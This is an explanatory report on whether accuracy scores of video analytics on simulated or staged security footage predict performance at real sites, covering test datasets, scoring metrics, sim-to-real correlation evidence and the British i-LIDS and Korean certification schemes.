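# Does accuracy on simulated security footage predict how video analytics performs in real deployments?

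## How video analytics works and why it is tested on simulated footage

Video analytics is software that processes security camera footage and raises an alert when it detects a particular kind of event, such as a person climbing into a fenced yard, an abandoned bag, a fall or a weapon. Sites use it because they have more cameras than their staff can watch. *MEVA* (Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that manufacturers shipped 180 million security cameras in 2019 and that a human operator can pay attention to the screens for about 20 minutes. The current international test standard for such software, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), includes criteria for intrusion, line crossing, wrong-way movement, loitering and unattended objects. A summary from NEK (2026), Norway's electrical standards body, separates a core ability (classifying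 objects, detecting that something stops or starts) from the more complex ability to detect whole scenarios.

Anyone choosing such a system wants to know beforehand how often it will miss an intruder and how often it will raise a false alarm, for example over a fox. The usual test is to run the software on recorded video, compare its alerts with the ground truth (labels for what happened and when) and compute a score. Much of that video is simulated footage, meaning that actors performed the incident, a game engine drew it, or a generative AI model produced it. The question is how well a score on simulated footage predicts field performance, meaning the system's detections, misses and false alarms at a working site in ordinary operation.

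### From camera to alert

Suppose someone climbs over the fence of a builder's yard at two in the morning and walks towards a van. Many things have to go right, in order, for a guard to find out.

The camera must produce a usable picture. Axis, a Swedish camera maker, recommends at least 50 lux, roughly the light of a dim living room, across the whole detection area for a day-and-night camera under artificial lighting. According to its manual, fog, direct light on the camera or a noisy image can reduce the contrast between a person and the background. The camera then compresses the video, because the raw stream would exceed the network's capacity. Compression discards fine detail and stores most frames only as differences from their neighbours, so a small dark figure against a dark fence can lose its outline. The network carries the stream to a server, and a congested link delays or drops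 frames. Some installations avoid this step by running the analytics inside the camera. Specifications from ONVIF, an industry body, let cameras and software from different makers work together and cover both arrangements.

The object detector, a neural network, then processes each frame and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "vehicle" and a confidence value. It might label a climber half hidden by a fence post as a person with confidence 0.55, or output no box for the climber at all. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one path per object. In the ONVIF data format that Axis documents for developers, the record for each frame holds the state of every tracked object. If the tracker loses the climber behind the van and starts a new path when the climber reappears, any rule that counts seconds restarts from zero.

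The event rule turns paths into events. Bosch offers rules that fire when an object crosses a virtual line (optionally in a chosen direction), enters an area, or moves only slightly within an area for a set time. Axis's *Loitering guard* adds limits on the object's size and a filter for swaying objects such as branches. Rules and detectors also have conditions that a buyer may never read. According to its manual, Axis's object analytics requires objects to move within the scene for at least two seconds and people to move in a "somewhat upright position", which excludes an intruder who crawls under the fence.

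Last, the system shows the alert to an operator only if its confidence reaches a threshold, which installers choose for each site. In a trade-press article, *Real-world data remains the test for AI video analytics*, the head of the software company Eluviant describes adjusting sensitivity at the start of each project to suit the environment and the customer's preference for more or fewer potential alerts. Eluviant's product shows the operator a confidence percentage with every alert, and a generative AI component checks the alert against the visible scene and supplies a second percentage. An installation's site set-up is its choice of camera, detection zone, threshold and time rules.

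Testing a single stage can overstate how well the whole chain performs. If each of five stages passes on 95 per cent of the intruders that reach it, and the stages fail independently, only 77 per cent of intruders trigger an alert (0.95 to the fifth power), although a test of any single stage would give 95 per cent. A test that feeds clean video files straight into the detector skips the camera and the network, and a test that scores boxes does not check the rule.

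### Why real test footage is scarce

Testing on recordings of real incidents from real sites is difficult because there are few of them. Acsintoae, Florescu and colleagues (2021), in *UBnormal*, count 158 abnormal events in the 317,398 frames of ShanghaiTech, a widely used dataset with 13 scenes. They also point out that it is unethical to fight or hurt people to obtain more video. Clips collected from the internet show real violence, but they are biased towards what people like to upload. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Pistachio*, write that violent incidents are frequent in such collections while infrastructure failures and rare accidents hardly appear. Corona and colleagues observe that UCF-Crime, a large collection of real incidents from real security cameras, contains little or no background video. False alarms mostly arise in the long hours when nothing happens, so a collection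 of incidents is poorly suited to testing for them.

Uneventful footage is plentiful, but someone still has to label it, if only to confirm that nothing happens in it. Labelling video accurately takes a lot of work. Corona and colleagues recorded 9,303 hours of video from fixed cameras and labelled 144 of them, about 1.5 per cent. Trained annotators marked the start and end of each activity, and experts audited the result. Crowd workers drew boxes around the people and objects, other crowd workers judged the boxes, and experts corrected the remaining errors. The labels were unusually good. When the team checked them against confident "false alarms" from competing systems, it found that it had missed fewer than 0.6 per cent of activities.

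Privacy rules also make real footage hard to collect. Aranjuelo, García and colleagues, in *Building Synthetic Simulated Environments for Configuring and Training Multi-camera Systems*, name the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a principal obstacle, because anyone who collects footage of people must take measures such as anonymisation. They add that internet video rarely fits a particular camera in a particular place (their own case is misplaced luggage in aircraft cabins), so a developer has to install cameras, write recording protocols and sometimes hire actors. Sharing footage is even harder. Duke MTMC, a dataset of unscripted activity from eight cameras, was once a standard resource for tracking research, but its makers withdrew it over privacy concerns.

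### Staged, rendered and generated footage

Staged footage is real camera video of events that people act out for the recording. A large example is MEVA, the dataset of Corona and colleagues, and an older one is the British government's i-LIDS library, which was used for certification. For MEVA, about a hundred actors spent three weeks performing 37 types of activity under 38 fixed cameras at an urban training centre run by the Indiana National Guard. Every actor signed a consent form, and restricted access to the site kept most bystanders out of view. The cameras, the weather (snow in March, extreme heat in May) and the people are real, but the events and how often they occur are invented. Actors given detailed individual scripts concentrated on following them and looked unnatural, so the MEVA team instead gave instructions to squads of five to eight and let each squad leader assign the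 roles. Only two of the 37 activities, abandoning a package and stealing an object, are threats.

Rendered footage is video that a graphics or game engine draws. Some rendered datasets, such as MOTSynth, come entirely from a video game, but UBnormal uses real backgrounds. Acsintoae and colleagues started with 29 photographs of streets, stations and offices, removed the people and cars, and animated 19 virtual characters in front of what remained. The dataset includes 22 types of abnormal event, such as seizures and car crashes. About half of its videos are abnormal, a much higher share than a working site would produce.

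A major advantage of rendered footage is that software can label it, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. Inside a game engine, according to *GTASA* (2026), every entity has an exact position in three dimensions and every action has a precise beginning and end. In the procedure Aranjuelo and colleagues describe, the user writes a file specifying cameras, lights and objects. The engine then renders the scene along with a second image that marks which pixels belong to which object, and a program reads the labels off that second image. However, UBnormal took 987 hours of computing to render, at about 15 seconds a frame, and four people then checked every video for errors such as impossible occlusions or faulty gravity.

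Generated footage is video produced by a generative AI model. For Pistachio, Li and colleagues start from a real photograph, and a video model generates the motion and the incident. Another recent benchmark, *Towards Scalable Video Anomaly Retrieval* (2025), starts from 41,315 written descriptions of normal and abnormal scenes, and cites privacy and the rarity of incidents as reasons for generating the video. Generation requires no scene-building and can produce almost any incident that someone can describe. But a video model, unlike a game engine, doesn't record exact positions and times that can be used as labels, so people had to mark the ground truth for the detection part of Pistachio.

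Another kind of simulated footage is the simulated copy, a rendered scene built to match a particular recording or site. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) provides copies of five driving sequences from KITTI, a dataset filmed from a moving car. The vehicles and camera follow their original paths, while the rendering engine produces the surfaces and light. The makers can then change one condition, such as adding fog or rain or turning the camera by 15 or 30 degrees, and keep the rest fixed. These copies matter a good deal for the question of prediction because a tester can run the same software on each rendered sequence and the real recording it matches. Staged, generated and other rendered footage usually has no matching real recording.

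Papers in this field call a dataset "real" if a camera filmed it, even if the events were staged. Acsintoae and colleagues note that the anomalies in most existing datasets are "usually staged", with the same few people running about or throwing things. A comparison of "synthetic" and "real" benchmarks may therefore compare rendered footage with staged footage and include no spontaneous incidents.

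### Training and testing

Developers use simulated footage to train models, adjusting a model's internal parameters until its output matches the labels. They also test finished models on it, counting the errors without changing the parameters. Most published research concerns training. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, call the use of synthetic data for validating and probing detectors "considerably less explored" than its use for training.

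Findings about simulated footage for one use, training or testing, should not be applied to the other. Training footage is useful if the model then works on real video, even if the footage doesn't look real. Hofmeijer and colleagues report several studies in which more variation in the images helped more than greater realism did. A purple van under green light may be excellent training material, but in a test it counts towards the score like any other case, even though it will never appear at a real site. Test footage is useful only if scores on it rise and fall with scores on real video.

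UBnormal has been used for both training and testing. As training material, it improved an existing anomaly detector's results on two camera-filmed datasets, Avenue and ShanghaiTech. In testing, detectors do not always score higher on simulated footage than on real footage. One reached 92.3 per cent on Avenue and 98.7 per cent on UCSD Ped2, another camera-filmed dataset, but only 59.3 per cent on UBnormal. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random abnormal frame above a random normal one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Acsintoae and colleagues think the likely cause of the low score is the greater variety of events and scenes in UBnormal. The animation could also be the cause, but we can't tell without real footage of the same events in the same places.

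A system's sim-to-real gap is the difference between its performance on simulated footage and on real footage. Papers on training usually use the term for the drop in performance when a model trained on synthetic images is run on real ones. For testing, the relevant gap is between the scores a single, fixed system gets on the two kinds of footage, however it was trained. Vendors seem wary of relying on the simulated score alone. In *Real-world data remains the test for AI video analytics*, a marketing manager at Genetec, a large maker of surveillance software, says that real footage remains essential for validation however much synthetic material was used in development. The article has no measurements to support this, though a company trying to save money on testing would be unlikely to make the claim.

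### How a test produces a score

In a made-up test, actors climb a fence 20 times in 50 hours of video from one camera. The system raises 24 alerts. Sixteen match a climb and eight do not, and four climbs trigger no alert.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 16 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false negatives, FN) |
| No climb | 8 (false positives, FP) | no natural count |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 16/24 = 0.67. Recall is the share of real events that trigger an alert: TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 = 0.80. The fourth cell is empty because there is no sensible way to count climbs that did not happen, so testers measure false alerts per unit of time. The false alarm rate in this example is 8 alerts in 50 camera-hours, or 3.8 per camera per day. Unlike that rate, precision depends heavily on prevalence, which is how often the event occurs in the footage.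 The actors set the prevalence in this example when they agreed to climb 20 times.

Scoring rules differ in detail. ActEV, a challenge that the US standards institute NIST runs on MEVA footage, uses the probability of a miss (1 minus recall) and the proportion of time the system reports an activity when there is none. An activity counts as missed unless the system detects it for at least one second.

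F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 32/44 = 0.73.

Two systems can have the same F1 but make different errors, so F1 alone can't show which one suits a particular site. Suppose a second system raises 13 alerts on the same video, 12 of them correct. Its F1 is 24/33, again 0.73. But it misses eight climbers where the first system missed four, and it gives one false alarm where the first gave eight. A prison and a shopping centre would choose differently between the two.

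Average precision (AP) summarises a detector over all thresholds at once. Sort its detections from most to least confident and go down the list. At each correct detection, multiply the precision so far by the gain in recall, then add up the products:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ.

If there are four people to find and the detections on the list are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, precision at the three correct detections is 1, 1 and 3/4. Each correct detection adds a quarter to recall, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.69. The detector never found the fourth person, who adds nothing to the total. Benchmarks smooth the curve in different ways, but the idea is the same.

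Much of the research on simulated footage reports average precision (AP), generally calculated from boxes in single frames. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the ground-truth box by a set amount, often half of the total area the two cover. AP measures only the detector, which is one stage of the chain, and it does so across thresholds most of which no installer would choose. A person who stays in view for ten seconds at 25 frames a second contributes 250 boxes to the AP calculation but gives the guard at most one useful alert.

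## What it means for a test score to predict field performance

People who say that a simulated test "predicts" field performance can mean at least five different things:

- The score equals the field figure (the level claim). A system that detects 90 per cent of intruders in the test detects 90 per cent at the site. A manager deciding how many guards to hire needs this.
- Systems that score better in the test do better in the field (the ranking claim). This is enough for a buyer who only has to choose between products.
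- Conditions that lower the score in the test also lower performance in the field (the condition claim). An installer could then use the test to decide where to add lighting.
- The system makes the same kinds of error in both places (the error claim), such as missing people who crawl. Developers need this to know what to fix.
- A pass mark in the test separates usable systems from unusable ones (the pass-mark claim). Certification depends on this.

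One of these claims can be true while another is false. The table below gives invented recall figures for three systems on two simulated tests and at a real site.

| System | Test P | Test Q | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Test P ranks the systems correctly, but its scores are 25 to 27 points higher than the field figures. Test Q's scores are within 7 points of the field figures for every system, but they rank the systems in reverse order. Suppose the site needs a recall of at least 0.65, which A and B reach in the field and C does not. With a pass mark of 0.85 on test P, all three systems pass. With a mark of 0.90, only C would have failed, but nobody could know to choose that mark without the field figures. With a pass mark of 0.65 on test Q, the best system fails and the worst passes.

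The condition and error claims can be wrong even when the ranking is right. System A misses 5 of 100 intruders on test P and 30 of 100 at the site. If the 5 all climbed at night and most of the 30 climbed with the low morning sun behind them, the misses on test P did not indicate that low sun would be a problem.

Whether a ranking survives depends on how much the gap differs between systems. Write T for a system's test score, F for its field figure and g for the gap T − F. Then A beats B in the field exactly when

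T_A − T_B > g_A − g_B.

If every system's accuracy drops by 40 points from the test to the field, their ranking stays the same. But a system that leads by 3 points on the test will fall behind its rival in the field if its accuracy drops by over 3 points more than the rival's.

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, found that systems ranked in the same order on synthetic and real drone images in one test but not in another. In the first test, four systems that detect debris on roads had lower F1 on AI-generated images than on real ones. In the second, four detectors looked for cars, pedestrians and other traffic. All four had higher average precision on the synthetic images, but three of the six pairwise comparisons reversed, and a different detector ranked first. The debris result rests on only 76 real images. The traffic result has no uncertainty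 estimates, so chance may explain some of the reversals.

Evidence on the condition claim from SHIFT, a large rendered driving dataset, is mixed. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues report in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* that changes in weather and light lowered detectors' accuracy in similar ways in SHIFT and in a real driving dataset. But the detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images and in clear weather in the rendered ones.

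### Measures of agreement

The natural measure for the level claim is the absolute gap between test and field scores, |T − F|, averaged over systems. This average is 0.26 for test P and 0.05 for test Q.

For the ranking claim, researchers mostly use the Pearson correlation across systems:

r = Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)(Fᵢ − F̄) / √[Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)² × Σ (Fᵢ − F̄)²],

where T̄ and F̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. Test P has r = 1.00 and test Q has r = −0.94. Adding 20 points to every test score leaves r unchanged, so a high r is no evidence for the level claim. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the systems' ranks instead of their scores. It is 1 for test P and −1 for test Q.

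The Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ sharply. Suppose four modern detectors score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 in a test and 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 and 0.67 in the field, and the tester adds an obsolete detector that scores 0.30 in the test and 0.20 in the field. The Pearson correlation across all five is 0.996, even though the four modern detectors rank in the opposite order in the field. The Spearman correlation is 0.

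Choosing the wrong candidate does little harm here, even with a Spearman correlation of zero, because the four candidates differ by at most 3 points in the field. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that Spearman correlation doesn't account for how far apart the misranked systems are, and uses the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) as an alternative. MMRV takes the largest field difference between each system and any other that the test ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all systems. It is 0.02 for the five detectors, 0.08 for test Q and 0 for test P.

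Judging a simulator by a Pearson correlation became common practice in robot navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab in three ways and loaded a 3D scan of each arrangement into a simulator. They ran nine navigation models over the same routes in the lab and the simulator, 810 runs in all. They called the correlation between simulated and real performance across the nine models the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC).

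For success rate, the SRCC was only 0.18. Nearly all the models reached their goals almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the SRCC was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the robot. In one of those pairs, the first model scored 0.69 in the simulator and 0.44 on the robot, while the second scored 0.64 and 0.59.

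Much of the problem came from a flaw in the simulator. A virtual robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real one stopped. The models had learned to cut corners by sliding. With sliding switched off, the SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, though five pairs were still in the wrong order. However, the team tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest correlation for these same nine models, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

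The SRCC is now standard in robotics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, warns that a low SRCC is a problem even when average performance on real robots is high, because developers can't tell whether an improvement in simulation will help on real robots. Matching the simulation to the real set-up can raise the SRCC substantially. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the SRCC was −0.475 for a general simulated benchmark and 0.895 for a simulation that copied the conditions of the real experiments.

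The meaning of such a correlation depends on what its points are. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) computes the SRCC across objects that a robot handles, not across systems, so a high value means that objects difficult in simulation are also difficult in reality. That supports something like the condition claim, but it wouldn't help a buyer compare systems.

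### Why a high correlation can be weak evidence

A correlation r measured over only a few systems is very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent interval comes from taking the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r, adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3) for n systems, and taking the hyperbolic tangent of both results. With five systems and r = 0.80, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99. Kadian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.844 over nine models, which gives an interval from 0.41 to 0.97.

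Recent results vary. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 between a simulator and a real-world leaderboard, over eight robot control programs. Because the Pearson correlation is so high, its confidence interval is fairly narrow even with eight programs, from 0.94 to 0.998. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five programs in another simulator and reports a Kendall's tau of only 0.60 between the simulated and real rankings. If there were no ties, 8 of the 10 pairs were in the right order.

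The interval also assumes that the systems are a random sample of those the tester cares about, and they rarely are. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found accurate rankings and a strong linear correlation across eight variants of a single control program. Such variants are likely to have similar gaps between simulated and real performance, which makes their ranking easier to preserve. A buyer comparing products from four vendors, built on different detectors and training data, can't count on the gaps being similar.

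When similar systems score almost the same, their order on real or synthetic images may be due to chance. To account for this, Zhi and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of their debris images and computed an interval for the difference in score between each pair of systems. They count a preference for one system as preserved if the real and synthetic intervals are both entirely above zero or both entirely below it, reversed if one is above and the other below, and unresolved if either includes zero. The debris test produced no reversals by this standard.

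Testing more systems narrows the interval but creates another difficulty. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, asks how much a tester could lose by picking, for each task, the system with the highest simulated score. The correlation in this case is pooled over every combination of system and task. With K systems, the largest possible loss in real success rate is at most

√(K(1 − r²)/2).

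The bound grows with K because a given correlation can allow more total squared error when there are more systems, and in the worst case all of that error contributes to picking the wrong system. The square root appears because swapping two systems whose real success rates differ by a small amount g adds only about g²/2 of squared error, but makes the tester's pick worse by g. With fifteen or more systems, a correlation of 0.9 doesn't rule out even the largest possible loss. Viola checked 51 correlations printed in eleven robotics papers, and none guaranteed a choice within five percentage points of the best. These are worst cases, and a typical simulator with the same correlation would do better.

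In one of Viola's examples, two simulators have the same correlation, 0.954, but choosing a system by one loses 6.7 points of success and by the other loses 20. This can happen because the correlation pools results across tasks, so a simulator can reach a high correlation by separating easy tasks from hard ones without reliably ranking the systems within each task. The same could happen with video analytics if someone pooled results across sites, since almost any product will find a well-lit car park easier than a wooded perimeter.

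### The inference, premise by premise

Anyone who reads a test score as an estimate of field performance relies on an argument like this:

1. The test images resemble those from the site's cameras.
2. The people and events in the test resemble those at the site.
3. The mix of events and non-events is similar, or the tester corrects for the difference.
4. The threshold and the rest of the site set-up are the same.
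5. "Correct alert" means the same thing in both places.
6. Therefore, the test score is close to the field figure, apart from chance.

Even if all five premises hold, chance alone can make a test score differ a good deal from field performance. In the earlier made-up test, the system detected 16 of 20 climbs, which gives a 95 per cent interval for its recall of 0.58 to 0.92.

A test score can also match field performance by luck. Blurred pictures at a site may lower recall while more conspicuous intruders raise it by about the same amount. The score would then be right at that site but could be wrong at the next. The ranking of systems can hold even when some premises are false, as long as this affects all the systems about equally.

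If the simulated and real images differ (premise 1), every system may lose accuracy, and their ranking changes if some depend more than others on what the simulation gets wrong. Even small defects can make simulated scores less predictive. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5 per cent of the surface triangles from their scanned rooms, the SRCC fell by 23 per cent.

Testing this premise separately requires holding the content of the images fixed. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, do this with pictures of cones. For each cone, they collect real and simulated image patches with a similar layout of labelled objects, then compare how accurately a detector draws its boxes in the two groups. They call the simulation a strong predictor if the two distributions of box accuracy are close. They also count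 the cones that have no counterpart in the other dataset, which shows how much of the real content the simulation never tested.

If the people and events differ (premise 2), a system may score well by relying on a cue that is useless at the site. Suppose every actor in a staged test runs. A system that raises an alert whenever someone runs will score well but miss an intruder who walks in. The test can then mispredict how systems rank at the site as well as how accurate they are, because the systems that gain most in the test are those that depend on the cue. Sliding along walls had the same effect on the navigation models.

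A different mix (premise 3) is the easiest failure to repair. If Rₖ is the recall for events of type k, and wₖ is that type's share of events at the site, then

site recall = Σ wₖRₖ.

Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of upright intruders and 50 per cent of crawling ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 0.70, but at a site where nine in ten intruders walk upright and the rest crawl, recall should be 0.86. Estimating precision also requires knowing how common intrusions are at the site. But reweighting test results to match a site cannot account for a type of event that the test left out. Zhi and colleagues found that the synthetic images in their traffic test had too few small targets and no labelled buses.

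If the threshold or another part of the set-up at the site differs from the test (premise 4), the test measures a different system from the one installed. The ranking of two products can also change, because one may detect more intruders at a low threshold and the other at a high one. Copying the threshold from the test may not be enough, because a detector could give a climber a confidence of 0.7 in a clean rendered image and 0.5 in a grainy real one. A threshold of 0.6 would then produce an alert in the test but not at the site.

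If "correct alert" has two meanings (premise 5), the scores differ partly because alerts are counted differently. When an employee who has forgotten a key climbs the fence, most tests would count the alert as correct, but the guard who has to walk over there would not. Labels can differ too. In a paired experiment by Fokkinga and colleagues, some apparent detector errors were correct detections of cars that the annotators of the real images had left unlabelled. The error claim is especially vulnerable to such differences, and the remedy is to score both kinds of footage by a single written rule.

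### "Accuracy on the line" and its exceptions

There is some reason to expect models' rankings to stay the same when the footage changes. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on images like their training data with their accuracy on images from a different source. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function (Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. On many pairs of datasets, the models then fell close to a straight line. For standard sets of everyday photographs, the line accounted for at least 99 per cent of the variance (R² ≥ 0.99).

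The line was usually not the diagonal, because models did worse on the changed images. So the ranking claim held and the level claim failed. If a tester knew the slope a and intercept b of the line from earlier systems, a new system's field accuracy would follow from

Φ⁻¹(F) = aΦ⁻¹(T) + b.

The case closest to security video used wildlife pictures from fixed camera traps, and the second test set came from cameras not used in training. R² was 0.881 for models first trained on a large general photo collection and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. The two groups also fell on different trend lines, so a tester would need to know how a vendor trained its system before converting a test score into an estimate of field performance.

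This evidence applies only indirectly to simulated footage. Miller and colleagues list no precise line for any dataset pair that goes from rendered to real images. Their rendered example compares two sets of rendered objects, the second with altered lighting and textures. In every pair, the first test set resembled the training data, whereas a simulated security test may resemble neither a product's training data nor the site.

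Miller and colleagues reported exceptions themselves. Among models that were 95 per cent accurate at detecting tumours in tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, to 95 per cent. The relation was also weaker when they added random noise to images, which matters for security footage because cameras produce noisy pictures in poor light.

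Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, re-examined the tissue slides and found that, among some models, higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new one. They found the same pattern on four of five further datasets. They think earlier studies missed it because those studies compared too narrow a range of models. Teney and colleagues varied the length of training and used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. They attribute the pattern to features that help in one place and mislead in another, such as a background that appears with one class in the first dataset and a different class in the second. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation.

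A high overall correlation can also hide a reversal on part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 2,980 models on pictures from three camera-trap locations and tested them at a fourth (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). The models' accuracy at the old locations had a correlation of 0.89 with their accuracy at the new one. The team then searched the 6,122 pictures from the new location for exceptions to this pattern, and found a subset of up to 1,000 with a correlation of −0.77. On those pictures, models that were more accurate at the old locations tended to be less accurate. The pictures left out of the subset included centred bobcats in daylight. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, and security systems have to handle partly hidden people in infrared footage every night.

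Because a large enough search can find a subset with a reversed correlation in any data, Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models that had played no part in the search, and the reversal persisted. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. It was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal covered about three quarters of the images in a chest X-ray dataset, but only about 6 per cent in a dataset of drawings and photographs.

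Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, did not show the reversal. Their correlation on the selected camera-trap pictures was 0.84. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take this as proof of robustness, since the models' training data may have included these datasets, or may differ equally from the old and new locations.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the straight line is common partly because of the datasets researchers choose. The paper works out when a change of data exposes a model's reliance on misleading cues, and finds that most leading benchmarks don't include such a change. Moving from simulated to real footage could easily include one. In a staged test on a closed site, every person in view at night may be playing an intruder, so a system that raises an alert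 for anyone it sees gets a high score. At a warehouse with a night shift, the same system would raise false alerts about the staff.

Some researchers try to forecast a model's accuracy in a new place without labelling any footage there, for example by measuring how often pairs of models agree. That would suit security sites, which have plenty of video but few labels. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement stops tracking accuracy when misleading cues are present, and in *ODP-Bench* (2025) current forecasting methods failed on datasets where such cues were strong.

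## Staged test libraries and the certificates based on them

Certificates for video analytics products are based on the claim that a product reaching a set score on test footage should be good enough to install. Britain ran a certification scheme called i-LIDS for more than a decade. South Korea still runs one, and an international standard for testing and grading these products appeared in February 2026.

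### The i-LIDS library

The name stands for Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems. The British Home Office, in *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), describes six scenarios that reflect government requirements. Four of them ask a system to detect an event in conventional camera footage:

| Scenario | What should trigger an alert | Camera views |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile zone | A person is in the strip between two security fences | 2 |
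| Parked vehicle | A vehicle has stood in a no-parking zone for over 60 seconds, or someone then gets out of it | 3 |
| Abandoned baggage | An object is still there over 60 seconds after its owner left the area | 2 |
| Doorway surveillance | A person enters or leaves through the door | 2 |

Another scenario covers attackers who approach on foot, by boat or swimming, and uses thermal cameras or infrared light. In the last scenario, a system must follow one person across five cameras in an airport.

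For each scenario in the table, the Home Office compiled three datasets of about 24 hours each. Developers could obtain the training set and the test set, both with labels. The Home Office kept the evaluation set private and used it to decide which products to approve.

In some i-LIDS sequences, people acted out the alarm events for the camera. The others contain only events that happened anyway, such as a car stopping for too long. This mixture makes i-LIDS more useful than a library of only staged incidents, because a system can raise false alarms over foxes and shadows that presumably nobody arranged. But 24 hours is a short time for counting false alarms. If a system raises none, a tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its true false alarm rate is below about three per camera per day.

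For each intrusion in a sterile zone, the labels give the time of day, the weather, the distance and how the intruder moved, such as crawling, rolling or walking with a ladder. They also record possible causes of false alarms, including rabbits, insects on the camera and the camera's switch from colour to monochrome. A tester can use the labels to calculate recall separately for, say, people who crawl at night, and to reweight the results for a site where intruders behave differently.

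### How the Home Office scored a system

The maker first ran its product on the whole public test set and had to report a score of at least 0.7. It was not allowed to use any of that set to configure the system. It then lent the Home Office a system with one channel optimised for each camera view in the scenario. Staff played the private footage into the system as a live video signal and logged the start of every alert. They ignored the first five minutes of each sequence, presumably to give the software time to adapt to the scene.

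A system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alert. Any later alert counted as false, so a system that responded after twelve seconds was marked down for both a miss and a false alarm. Ten seconds is a sensible limit at a fence, where an intruder can quickly get out of view, but less so for parked vehicles. The event starts once the vehicle has stood still for 60 seconds, so an alert at 65 seconds was correct, but alerts at 55 and 75 seconds were errors. A guard would find all three equally useful, so some of the errors in an i-LIDS score would not matter at a real site.

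The Home Office combined precision P and recall R into a weighted version of F1:

F1 = (α + 1)RP / (R + αP).

The guide calls α the "recall bias". With α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary F1. The larger α is, the more weight the score gives to recall over precision. Each scenario has two values of α because a manufacturer could submit a product for either of two roles. In the "operational alert" role, the system alerts a guard in real time, and α runs from 0.35 for abandoned baggage to 0.65 for sterile zones. In the "event recording" role, the system only selects video for someone to review later, so false alarms matter less, and α runs from 24 for doorways to 75 for sterile zones.

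The two systems from the earlier made-up fence test show how much the weight matters. Their ordinary F1 was the same, 0.73, but the first caught more climbers and the second gave fewer false alarms. With the sterile zone weight for operational alerts, the first system scores

1.65 × 0.80 × 0.667 / (0.80 + 0.65 × 0.667) = 0.71.

The same calculation for both systems and both roles gives:

| | Recall | Precision | F1, α = 0.65 | F1, α = 75 |
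|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Second system | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The second system is better for live alerts and much worse for recording. CPNI, the government centre that funded i-LIDS, gives a reason to favour precision when guarding a fence. Its *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017) warns that large numbers of false alarms make operators complacent, and that they then ignore true ones.

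A buyer cannot tell from a weighted F1 score how many intruders a system misses. With α = 0.65, a system that never gives a false alarm reaches the entry score of 0.7 with a recall of only 0.48, and a score of 0.9 with a recall of 0.78. The Home Office set the mark for approval considerably higher than 0.7 but did not publish it. It gave the government a full assessment of each system and told the maker about the system's deficiencies. A private buyer who saw only the i-LIDS logo in a brochure could not work out the system's overall recall or its recall for specific cases, such as people crawling at night.

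### The South Korean certificate

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) certifies products separately for each kind of event. *AI-Based Intelligent CCTV Detection Performance Improvement* (Ryu and Kim, 2023) lists 16 test fields, including intrusion, loitering, abandoned objects, fights, arson and falls. About 140 companies held a certificate by October 2023.

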